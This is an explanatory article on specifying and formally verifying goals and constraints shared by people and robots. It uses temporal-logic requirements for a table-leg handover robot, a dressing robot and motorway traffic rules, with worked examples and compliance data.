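# Verifiable goals and constraints for people and robots, and whether they can be tested repeatably

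## What does it mean for a person and a robot to share a goal or a constraint?

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with or near people, such as an arm that passes tools to a mechanic, a machine that steadies a patient relearning to walk, or a car that merges into a lane of human drivers. Formal verification is a branch of computer science that uses logic to prove that a system behaves as its designers require. The two fields developed largely separately. Engineers who now combine them try to write down what a person and a robot should achieve together, and what each must avoid, precisely enough for a computer to check. They then try to find out whether a real robot meets these requirements around real people.

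Handing over a part is a simple example. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. When the worker signals to start, the robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and says it is ready. The worker answers, looks at the leg and pulls on it gently. The robot then uses its sensors to check three conditions: whether the worker is looking at the leg, whether someone is pulling on it, and whether the worker's hand is on it. If all three hold within a set time, the robot should let go of the leg. Otherwise it should keep hold of it and end the attempt.

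### Three senses of "shared"

Engineers may mean any of three things when they call a goal or a constraint in such a task "shared", and each meaning needs different evidence.

Sharing a goal may mean having a joint goal, which neither the person nor the robot can reach alone. The transfer of the table leg is a joint goal because it requires the robot to let go of the leg and the worker to take it.

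A person and a robot may share a constraint in the sense that the same rule binds each of them separately. Traffic law is the standard example. Cohen and Levesque (1991) observed in *Teamwork* that signs and rules coordinate ordinary drivers, yet nobody would call this teamwork. Two drivers who obey the same speed limit may be going to different towns and not care whether the other arrives. A driverless car shares the rules in the same way. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a car that never exceeds the speed limit and always keeps a safe distance from other cars. They also show why a prohibition is seldom enough. The safest way to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road a car that did this might never merge.

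Or they may mean a limit that people impose on the robot alone. BERT 2's hand must move at less than 250 millimetres per second whenever the robot is within 10 centimetres of the worker. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016), which studies the same handover, gives a speed limit of 0.25 radians per second for the robot's joints. The worker has no matching duty and may not know about the limit. The worker and the robot share it only in the sense that it protects the worker's interests.

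An imposed limit is the easiest of these to check, because it only requires measuring speed and distance. A common rule takes more instruments, since both parties can break it, but it still concerns observable behavior. A joint goal is harder to check, because a good outcome does not prove that the parties shared a goal. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, describe two crooks who independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the alarms, and by luck the halves are different, so both get in. Each succeeds because of the other's efforts, but they do not act together. The same can happen in a handover if a sleeve brushes the table leg, the robot lets go, and the leg drops into a hand that happens to be underneath. A test that counted only completed transfers would record this as a success.

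### What a joint goal commits each party to

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the classic formal account of a joint goal. Its example is a convoy of two cars, in which driver B follows driver A until B knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends only to do his part for as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The arrangement is fragile even if neither driver would do this. B may make other plans after an unexpected turn by A, thinking that A has given up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

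This problem remains if the pair is treated as a single agent that keeps its goal until both members believe it is achieved or impossible. If only one member discovers that the goal is impossible, that member must drop it at once, because a rational agent does not pursue what it believes to be impossible. The pair has then failed to keep the goal until both believed it was impossible, so by this definition they never had a joint goal.

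Levesque and colleagues therefore define what they call a joint persistent goal. It rests on mutual belief: each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, believes that the other believes that they believe it, and so on without end. Let *p* be the goal, "the worker has the leg", and let *q* be the reason for it, "this table needs the leg". The worker and the robot have *p* as a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

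1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, or that it never will be, or that *q* no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a "weak goal".

The weak goal allows for one party privately discovering that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. A party has *p* as a weak goal if it does not believe that *p* is true and wants it to be, if it believes that *p* is true and wants both parties to know this, or if it believes that *p* can never be true and wants both parties to know that.

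It follows that a party must report failure. Suppose the gripper jams and the robot's program records that it cannot deliver the leg. The robot is no longer pursuing the transfer and does not believe that the transfer has happened, so its only remaining weak goal is to make the failure known to both parties. Condition 3 applies until both know, so the robot must keep that goal until then. Levesque and colleagues prove this as a theorem, provided that the robot does not change its mind about the impossibility, and they assume that the two can always communicate. A similar theorem covers success. In lecture slides on the theory, Peter Stone adds irrelevance to the weak goal, so a party that privately finds the goal pointless, perhaps because the order for the table has been cancelled, must make that known as well.

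An engineer can turn the theorem into a requirement that a computer can check: whenever the program records that the transfer is impossible, the robot must announce this to the worker within, say, two seconds. The computer can read the robot's "belief" as a value in its memory and detect the announcement through a microphone. This requirement is weaker than the theorem, because a worker in ear defenders may miss the announcement. Asking the worker to acknowledge it would narrow that gap. The requirements that Webster and colleagues listed for BERT 2 are less demanding, since the robot must reach a decision in time but need not tell the worker when it has decided to keep the leg.

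The definition applies equally to the person and the robot, so a worker who is called away must also notify the robot. A designer can't program the worker to do this, but can instruct the worker, or give the robot a time limit after which it stops waiting, as BERT 2's designers did.

Friedenberg and Halpern object that accounts of this kind require too much belief. In their example, an earthquake has brought down a building. Rescuers go in and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it arrives after nearly eight. By then it has to allow for the possibility that the rescuers have given up on it, so the parties have no common belief (their term for mutual belief). A robot that required common belief would not start, and everyone would wait a week for heavier machinery. Friedenberg and Halpern propose a weaker condition, action-stamped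 common belief, which requires each party to have the right beliefs only when it acts. It must believe then that the others do their parts when their turns come, that they hold the same belief when they act, and so on. The rescuers believed this while they braced the roof, and the robot believes it when it arrives, so they meet the condition.

They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when everyone who acts believes, at the time of acting, that all will play their parts. The proof is short because the property they require of joint behaviour is already close to the condition, but the result is still useful in practice. In a handover, the worker takes hold before the robot lets go, so what the worker believes while the robot is still fetching the leg does not matter. Two parties who must act at the same instant, as when lifting a heavy panel, still need full common belief. The weaker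 condition concerns only what the parties believe about each other's actions, so it does not replace the duty to report failure, which comes from the commitment in the older theory.

### Why a person's beliefs are hard to observe

An engineer can read the robot's half of a mutual belief from its memory, but there is no such record of the worker's half. Researchers who study how well people keep track of a situation usually pause the task to question them or give them a questionnaire afterwards, as Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. Pausing interrupts the task being tested, and a questionnaire relies on what people remember.

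Alternatively, the robot can infer what the person believes. Kolb and colleagues built a robot that follows a person through a house where someone has moved most of the objects. The program uses the person's position and the direction of their hips and shoulders to work out which objects they could have seen, then updates a map of where the person thinks each object is. Error is the average distance, per object, between this map and the person's own. The researchers calculated this in a simulated house, where the software could supply what the simulated person had in view. The comparison therefore shows how well a robot can reconstruct what someone could have seen, but a real person may look straight at a cup and not notice it. The inferred beliefs also cover only objects and their locations, not what the person thinks the robot will do, which is the starting point for mutual belief.

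*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots, ranks inferring intentions as more mature than inferring beliefs or shared knowledge, though the methods depend on either assumptions about how people behave or enough training data. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), one participant described an unsafe moment when a version of the system without self-correction wrongly detected a wish to cooperate and the robot came towards them. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces a deeper difficulty to the psychology experiments from which roboticists borrowed the idea of inferring mental states. Those experiments treated understanding another mind as working out its contents from behaviour alone.

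Engineers often avoid the problem by using a physical state in place of the mental one. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) describes a robot that checks a person's grasp before letting go of an object. A firm grasp and an accidental touch can produce the same force reading, so the robot nudges the object up and down. A firm grasp resists in both directions, while a light touch resists in only one. The robot lets go once it is 99% confident that the hand can support half the object's weight and push back with half a newton both upwards and downwards.

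Twelve blindfolded people received 30 kinds of rigid object from this robot, and 97.5% of the handovers succeeded. The success rate was 67.5% with a rule that released the object once the force passed one newton, and 65.0% with a rule that waited for the person to take most of the weight. A handover counted as a success if a majority of three judges, who watched video without knowing which method was in use, decided that the person had a firm grasp at the moment of release. These judgments are good evidence of whether the person had grasped the object. They don't show what the person intended, but the grasp may be all the robot needs to detect before letting go of a rigid object.

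### The basic terms, applied to the handover

A *requirement* is a statement of what the robot, or the person and robot together, must do or avoid. One of BERT 2's requirements is "If the human is not ready, the robot shall not hand over the object." This English wording is too vague to check because "ready" could mean many things. A *specification* is a set of requirements written in a formal language, together with the assumptions they rest on. In BERT 2's specification, "ready" means the three sensor conditions, and the rest of the requirement is written in a temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

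Requirements differ in what it takes to show that a robot has broken them. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite recording can show that it was broken, for example by showing BERT 2 letting go while the worker is not ready. A *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object". No finite recording can refute it, since the robot might still let go a minute after the recording ends. Engineers therefore add deadlines. Webster and colleagues still call the result liveness, but strictly speaking a requirement with a deadline is a safety property, because a finite recording can show that the deadline was missed. Some requirements are neither, such as that BERT 2 should complete at least 95% of handovers in a hypothetical factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.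 No single handover can break such a requirement.

A proof is about a *model*, a simplified mathematical description of the robot, the person and their surroundings. The model for BERT 2 is about 300 lines of code, with four modules for the person, four for the robot and its sensors, and one for keeping time. An *assumption* is a condition that the person or surroundings must meet for the guarantee to hold. In this model, the person never gets bored or walks off, always looks at the leg and always pulls correctly. The sensors are right 95% of the time, a figure Webster and colleagues chose as a first estimate because they had no measurements. They wanted to examine the robot's reliability in typical use, so an ideal worker was a reasonable choice, but a proof about this model does not cover a distracted worker.

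*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, while *validation* is checking that the specification and the system are what people need. Comparing the two handover robots shows the difference. Li and colleagues blindfolded their participants partly to mimic people who cannot see the object, such as a mechanic working under a vehicle. BERT 2 requires the receiver to look at the object. If that mechanic reached out without turning to look, BERT 2 would follow its specification by keeping hold of the tool every time, so it would pass verification even though the mechanic would never get the tool.

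### Four ways of gaining confidence

Attempts to verify people and robots together go back at least to *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005), which was written with space missions in mind. In one example, an astronaut on Mars interrupts a robot that is taking photographs and sends it elsewhere. The robot should stop at once, take the picture at the right place and resume its earlier task when told to. Fisher and colleagues proposed describing the people as software agents with beliefs and intentions, but noted that people, unlike software, do not follow well-defined protocols.

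In February 2019 Rachid Alami, Kerstin Eder, Guy Hoffman and Hadas Kress-Gazit brought the separate research communities together at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Their announcement, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), described a person who works with a robot as an autonomous agent whose intentions, beliefs and actions interact with the robot's, and rejected the habit of treating the person as part of the robot's surroundings. The organisers found that researchers in human-robot interaction had models of people but rarely formal specifications, and that verification researchers had paid little attention to the person. They left open what guarantees, "if any", are possible with a person involved. Progress since then has been uneven. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) still describes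 human-robot interaction as an area where such methods could have a strong impact.

The seminar led to an article by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, which groups the ways of gaining confidence in a robot into four kinds. In *synthesis*, a computer generates the robot's control program from the specification, so that the program is correct by construction. In *verification at design time*, engineers check an existing design. They may use model checking, an automatic search through every behaviour of a model for one that breaks a requirement, or prove the requirement from axioms. If the design fails, a model checker returns a *counterexample*, a concrete sequence of events that breaks the requirement. In *runtime monitoring*, a program checks requirements while the robot is operating. For example, it could compare BERT 2's hand speed with the distance to the worker and stop the arm if the robot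 breaks a requirement. In *testing*, engineers run chosen scenarios, in simulation or with real people, and observe the results.

This order runs from the most exhaustive approach to the least, and from the most abstract to the most realistic. Synthesis has to consider everything the person might do and also search for a suitable response, so it needs the most computation and the coarsest model. Design-time verification also examines every behaviour, but only for one given design. Monitoring covers only the runs that occur, and testing covers only the runs someone thought to try, but these less exhaustive approaches can deal with the robot in far more detail. The model of BERT 2 represents all problems with the pressure sensor as a 5% chance of a wrong reading. The simulator runs the robot's real control code and includes errors that arise when the leg wobbles in the gripper. Laboratory trials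 use the real leg and a real person, but volunteers, equipment and safety rules keep the number of trials small.

Research on formal methods for robots has relied heavily on model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, monitoring in 24, theorem proving in 18, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15. The survey covers mobile robots in general and did not aim to count testing, so it shows which methods verification researchers use, not which work best with people. Only 31 of the papers (17%) combined different formal approaches, although Kress-Gazit and colleagues hold that no single technique is sufficient.

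Combining approaches helps when they can expose one another's errors, as when a simulation contradicts a model. It helps less when the specification omits a requirement, because all four approaches check the robot against that specification. If the specification doesn't require the robot to announce a failed handover, a synthesised controller may not announce it, a model checker will find no violation, a monitor will raise no alarm, and a test will pass unless someone present notices that the worker is still waiting.

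## How does a sentence become a requirement that a computer can check?

BERT 2's designers began with English sentences such as "If the human is not ready, the robot shall not hand over the object." Before a computer can check a sentence like this, someone has to decide which observable facts it refers to and when they must hold. The three sensor conditions define "ready", and temporal logic expresses the timing.

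### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Applied to a robot, it treats each run as a sequence of states, like the frames of a film. Each state records which of a fixed list of simple statements, called atomic propositions, are true at that point. Two are enough for the handover. *Ready* is true when all three sensor conditions hold, and *release* is true when the robot opens its gripper.

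Ordinary logic supplies "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if ... then" (→). LTL adds operators that look forward from a given state:

- X *p* ("next"): *p* is true in the next state.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* is true in this state or a later one.
- G *p* ("always"): *p* is true in this state and every later one.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true in every state before that.

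Suppose the robot records the following run, and the last state then repeats forever.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ready* | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| *release* | no | no | no | yes | no |

At state 0, F *release* is true and G ¬*release* is false because the gripper opens in state 3. X *ready* is false because the worker is not ready in state 1. The formula (¬*release*) U *ready* is true because the worker becomes ready in state 2 and the gripper stays closed in states 0 and 1.

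The safety requirement takes three steps to translate. "The human is not ready" becomes ¬*ready*, and "shall not hand over" becomes ¬*release*. The word "if" joins them: ¬*ready* → ¬*release*. The English has no word for time, but the designers meant the rule to apply throughout, so the formula needs an "always":

G (¬*ready* → ¬*release*)

Without the G, the formula would constrain only state 0. A robot that opened its gripper in state 4, after the worker had looked away, would still satisfy it.

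The matching liveness requirement is "If the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object." The obvious translation, G (*ready* → *release*), is too strict. It requires the gripper to open in the very state in which the sensors first report that the worker is ready, and the run above breaks it in state 2. The robot needs time to act, so the formula needs an "eventually":

G (*ready* → F *release*)

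The run satisfies this. So would a run in which the worker waited an hour, which is why engineers add a deadline.

### Distances, speeds and forces

A proposition is either true or false, so LTL treats a hand moving at 249 millimetres per second the same as one standing still. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons between a measured quantity and a threshold, and attaches time intervals to the operators. The formula F[0,2] (*pull* ≥ 1) means that the pull on the object reaches at least one newton within two seconds.

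STL also gives each run a *robustness* score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. The size of the score shows by how much. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* sets out the rules for calculating it. The score of a comparison is the distance from the threshold. "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, because a single violation breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the highest, because the condition only has to hold once.

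Suppose a sensor reads the pull every half second and gives 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4 newtons. Subtracting the 1-newton threshold leaves −0.8, −0.4, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The highest is positive, so the worker pulled hard enough, exceeding the threshold by 0.3 newtons.

BERT 2's speed limit takes one more step because it applies only near the worker: always, if the hand is within 10 centimetres of the worker, its speed is below 250 millimetres per second. A run satisfies an "if ... then" requirement when the condition is false or the consequence is true, so the score is the larger of those two margins. Distance and speed have different units, so this example divides each margin by its own limit before comparing them.

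| Time (s) | Distance (cm) | Speed (mm/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 28 | 400 | +1.80 | −0.60 | +1.80 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 320 | +0.70 | −0.28 | +0.70 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 230 | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 120 | −0.60 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

The run scores +0.08, the lowest figure in the last column. The robot kept the rule and came closest to breaking it at 0.6 seconds, when its hand was moving at 8% below the speed limit. If the third reading had been 270 millimetres per second, the score would have been −0.08.

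Dividing by other numbers would change the score's size but never its sign. The score ignores how long a lapse lasts, so a brief one and a long one can score the same. It also depends on when the sensor takes its readings. If the hand in this example slowed steadily between the second and third readings, it was moving at about 246 millimetres per second when it came within 10 centimetres, and the true margin was below 0.02.

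Scoring a finished recording against an STL formula is easy, but proving that a robot will satisfy the formula in every possible run is much harder. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* notes that such problems are generally decidable for LTL but undecidable for STL, so no algorithm can settle every STL case. Metric temporal logic is a compromise that keeps STL's time intervals but uses true-or-false propositions, as LTL does.

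### Writing formulas by hand

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into LTL, and the most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Students on a university logic course got 47% of the translations wrong. Researchers who already knew LTL, most of whom worked in formal verification, got 28% wrong. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, getting about 23% and 15% wrong. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had tripped up an earlier class, so engineers may do better on routine requirements. But the sentences were short and described nothing more complicated than a panel of three coloured lights.

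A second reader may not catch the mistakes. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of STL constraints for a player in a simple capture-the-flag game and asked whether the constraints would keep the player safe and let it finish its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average, and tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence.

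One remedy is to reuse formulas that someone has already checked. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need with a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F (*kitchen* ∧ F *office*), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the expert must add (¬*office*) U *kitchen*, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has been to the kitchen.

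Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them, each with a name, a plain statement of its purpose and a template formula. An engineer chooses a pattern, such as "ordered visit" or "global avoidance", and fills in the rooms. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications, or 92%.

The patterns mostly cover where a robot goes and what triggers its actions, so other kinds of work need additions. In *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) applied the catalogue, which had by then grown to 28 patterns, to 116 requirements for space missions. They had to add five patterns for things such as mission phases and keep-out zones. The English requirements often didn't specify timing, so the team usually inferred it from descriptions of the mission.

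### Structured English

Engineers using NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) write requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English with a fixed order of fields, and the tool generates the formulas. A requirement must name a component, contain the word "shall" and give a response. It may also include a mode of operation, a condition, a timing and a probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes the probability field, a recent addition.

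For a robot that helps people dress, one requirement is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". With shorter names, FRET turns it into this:

G ((¬*lost* ∧ X *lost*) → X *stopped*) ∧ (*lost* → *stopped*)

The first part covers any moment when the robot loses track of the person, meaning *lost* is false in one state and true in the next. The second part covers a run that begins with the person already lost. FRET adds this second part automatically, and few people would think to include it themselves.

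FRET can't check whether the engineer chose the right words. "Upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true, so the formula above requires the robot to be still at the moment it loses the person but lets it move again one state later, even if the person is still lost. "Whenever" would give G (*lost* → *stopped*), which requires the robot to stay still for as long as the person is lost. The two words are close in everyday English, and an engineer who confuses them gets a well-formed formula for the wrong behaviour. FRET provides a diagram of each requirement's meaning to help engineers notice such mistakes.

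Writing a requirement in fields also raises questions that a loose sentence doesn't. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements. The team expanded these to 42 after talking with the partner's experts and studying the test cases. FRET can pass its output to a model checker or a runtime monitor generator, but it has no way to write "for every person in the room". In one project, the team had to work around this with extra variables.

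No experiment like that of Greenman and colleagues has tested FRET or the pattern catalogues, so their advantage over handwritten formulas is plausible but unmeasured. Both remove mistakes in the use of operators, but not mistakes about what the robot ought to do. Language models that translate ordinary English into temporal logic don't remove that second kind of mistake either.

### 146 requirements for a dressing robot

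*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a translation for a robot that touches people. The robot finds a garment, prepares it, approaches the person and guides their arm into the sleeve. Earlier work had examined what could go wrong at each stage, through human error or the robot acting too early, too late, wrongly or not at all, and had produced 146 requirements in English.

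Two researchers wrote the requirements in FRETISH. An expert on the dressing robot checked each result against the intended behaviour, and an expert on FRET checked the formalisation. Over ten weeks, the team spent about ten hours with the dressing expert clarifying unclear requirements. That is only about four minutes per requirement, not counting the time spent writing and checking. The team did not count how many requirements changed as a result.

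The 146 English requirements became 117 unique formal ones, through splitting and merging. One original requirement dealt with a person who obstructs the robot's path. It called for the robot to track the person, give an alert at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, so it was unclear whether a robot that only gave alerts would comply. Chakraborty and colleagues split it into three:

- If a collision is possible, the robot pauses and reminds the person to keep still.
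- If the person moves out of the robot's range, the robot alerts them.
- If the robot detects a risk of collision, it makes an emergency stop.

The pause-and-remind requirement was identical to one that the hazard analysis had produced for a different stage of dressing. The team counted the two as one requirement but kept both records, so that an engineer can trace the formula to both hazards.

Merging requirements can lose meaning. One English requirement was that the robot should listen for the person's speech while giving spoken feedback, and another was that it should stop the feedback when the person speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the robot to stop talking once it has detected speech. A robot with its microphone off never detects speech, so it would satisfy this formula while ignoring someone telling it to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues noticed this and warn against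 treating requirements as equivalent merely because their formulas match.

Of the 117 requirements, 44 use the timing word "immediately" and 38 use "before", which together make up 70%. Only three use "eventually", although it was among the most common timings in the four earlier projects that Farrell and colleagues describe. "Immediately" and "before" reflect the task, because a person with one arm in a sleeve needs the robot to react at once and to do things in the right order.

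In FRET, a requirement that one event come before another can be met even if neither happens. For example, one requirement is that correct dressing must come before the robot marks the task complete. FRET's formula forbids marking the task complete too early, but a robot that never finishes dressing anyone also satisfies it. The requirements for reporting failure have the same weakness if "before" has the same meaning there. When the garment will not move, the robot must immediately record a problem and pause, and must notify the person and ask for input before it continues. A robot that pauses and never continues would meet both requirements without notifying anyone, and the person could be left waiting with an arm in the sleeve. A time limit on the notification would prevent this.

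In the published examples, the word before "shall" is always "Robot", so the requirements set limits and duties only for the robot, even when the task is joint. The person appears in the conditions, as someone who speaks or goes out of view, and in the responses, as someone the robot must notify, remind or ask for input. If the person should do something, such as leave the garment where it is, the requirement is that the robot remind them.

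### Who chooses the numbers?

One English requirement was that the robot should take corrective action "in a timely manner". In FRETISH, this became a requirement to act within 30 seconds. In another requirement, "timely" became five ticks, or steps of the model's clock. The robot also had to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9.

Chakraborty and colleagues took these values from the dressing expert's experience with laboratory experiments. They point out that FRET can show that a number is missing but can't determine what it should be. Such an expert is well placed to say what the robot can achieve, but the people it will dress have a better claim to decide how long someone should have to wait with a twisted sleeve. The 0.9 allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. Whether that is acceptable depends on how hard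 the arm can hit and what other protection there is, and a regulator would want a say if the product were on sale.

Writing down the number at least gives these people something to object to. It also shows that the collision requirement sets a minimum rate of detection but no maximum rate of false alarms. A robot that reported a collision at every moment would meet the requirement, even though it would never dress anyone.

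The word "immediately" also leaves a number unstated. In FRETISH it means at the same timepoint as the triggering event. A timepoint is a step in the model, and Chakraborty and colleagues stress that meeting the requirement there does not show that the physical robot responds without delay. Suppose the robot's program updates its propositions ten times a second and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to brake. After the camera loses the person, up to 0.1 seconds may pass before the program records the loss, and the arm then keeps moving for another 0.2 seconds.

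If the requirement is taken literally, this robot breaks it every time. Its engineers could define *stopped* as "the program has sent the stop command", but then the requirement would hold while the arm was still moving. They could make each step of the model long enough to include braking, but that would hide the delay. Or they could replace "immediately" with "within 0.3 seconds", which they can test by timing the arm.

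### Traffic rules for people and machines

Traffic law already binds people, so researchers can write a rule in logic and check how well human drivers follow it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They drew on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first rewrote each rule in precise English, so that lawyers could check it without reading formulas. Then they defined the terms, such as "in the same lane", and combined them in metric temporal logic.

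Under the law, a driver must leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In the formal version, a car must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, except for three seconds after that vehicle cuts in. The safe distance is

*d* = *v*²/2*a* − *w*²/2*b* + *vt*

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *t* its reaction time, and *w* and *b* are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. It is the car's own braking distance, minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set *a* at 10 metres per second squared, *b* at 10.5 and *t* at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0, or about 11 metres.

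They checked eight rules against drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not obstruct the flow of traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
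| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight together | 36.56% |

A low figure may mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. The safe-distance formula is lenient because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a machine. A driver who needed a full second would require about 32 metres in the example above. The 37% who failed were therefore too close even for a driver with very quick reactions.

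The stop sign is a less clear case. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives formulas for five junction rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. The traffic regulations require drivers to stop at a stop sign and give way. In the formula, a car must stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line. About 90% of vehicles recorded at two German junctions met this condition. Many of the others rolled through slowly, which is an offence on any reading, but some stopped on the line or just past it. The researchers chose the three-second minimum, so a driver who stopped for two seconds would also fail.

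The 90% also overstates how well drivers obeyed the rule, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break it. The emergency-lane rule scored 100% because the recordings contained no congestion, so no vehicle could break it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns about its own compliance scores, which divide the number of violations by all the time steps in a run. If a rule applies in only 10 steps out of 1,000 and the car breaks it in all 10, the car still scores 99%. Such scores allow a fair comparison of two controllers in the same traffic, but they don't measure how safe either one is.

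The formal rules remain in use for automated vehicles. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, applies the same safe-distance formula to driving decisions proposed by a language model. The formula applies equally to human drivers and machines, but a vehicle that follows the rule can't assume that the drivers around it will. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from junctions with traffic lights in several Chinese cities, reports that 18% of motor vehicles ran a red light at one site in Chongqing, as did 42% of bicycles and other non-motorised traffic in Tianjin.

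## How can a set of requirements be checked for contradictions?

Requirements that look sensible one at a time may be impossible to meet together. A computer can check for such contradictions before anyone builds the robot. The weaker test is whether the requirements are *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one possible course of events fulfils all of them. The stronger test is whether they are *realisable*, meaning that the robot can fulfil them whatever the person and surroundings do within the stated assumptions. The stronger test matters most when people take part, because requirements may be satisfiable only if the person happens to act in a way that helps.

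### A requirement that calls for foresight

Suppose a designer wants BERT 2 to open its gripper just before the worker pulls, so that the worker never tugs against a closed hand. In LTL, with ↔ for "exactly when", the requirement is:

G (*release* ↔ X *pull*)

The robot must release in a step exactly when the worker pulls in the next one. This requirement is satisfiable, because a run fulfils it if the robot releases only in step 2 and the worker pulls only in step 3.

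It is not realisable, because the robot has to act before it finds out what the worker will do. If the robot lets go, the worker may not pull, and if it holds on, the worker may pull, so either choice can break the requirement one step later. The reverse formula, G (*pull* ↔ X *release*), is realisable, because the robot only has to remember whether the worker has just pulled. *SemML* (2025), which describes a tool for generating controllers, uses a formula of this form as its example of a realisable one.

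An assumption about the worker can rescue the original requirement. Let *signal* be true in any step in which the worker says "ready", and assume that no pull comes without a signal one step earlier: G (X *pull* → *signal*). This rules out surprise pulls, but it is still too weak, because a worker who has said "ready" may hesitate. The robot would again have to guess. The assumption has to work in both directions:

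G (*signal* ↔ X *pull*)

Now the robot can release exactly when it hears "ready". *Release* and *signal* are then true in the same steps. By the assumption, *signal* is true exactly when a pull comes next, so *release* is also true exactly when a pull comes next, as the designer wanted.

The guarantee now holds only if the worker never hesitates after saying "ready". The full specification has the form "if the assumption holds, the requirement holds", and one hesitation makes the assumption false for the whole run. From then on, the robot can do anything, including dropping the next leg, without violating the specification.

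The strategy also requires the robot to hear the word and open its gripper within the same step. If its program sets its outputs before reading its inputs, the worker would have to say "ready" two steps ahead. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example of an assumption that is too weak for a system that works in this order.

### Searching for one acceptable run

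To test satisfiability, a computer can translate the requirements into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run one state at a time. The machine for G (*ready* → F *release*) needs two states, "nothing owed" and "release owed". It starts in "nothing owed", moves to "release owed" if the worker is ready and the robot does not release in that step, and moves back when the robot releases. "Nothing owed" is an accepting state, and the machine accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. If the robot never responds to a ready worker, the machine stays in "release owed" forever and so rejects the run.

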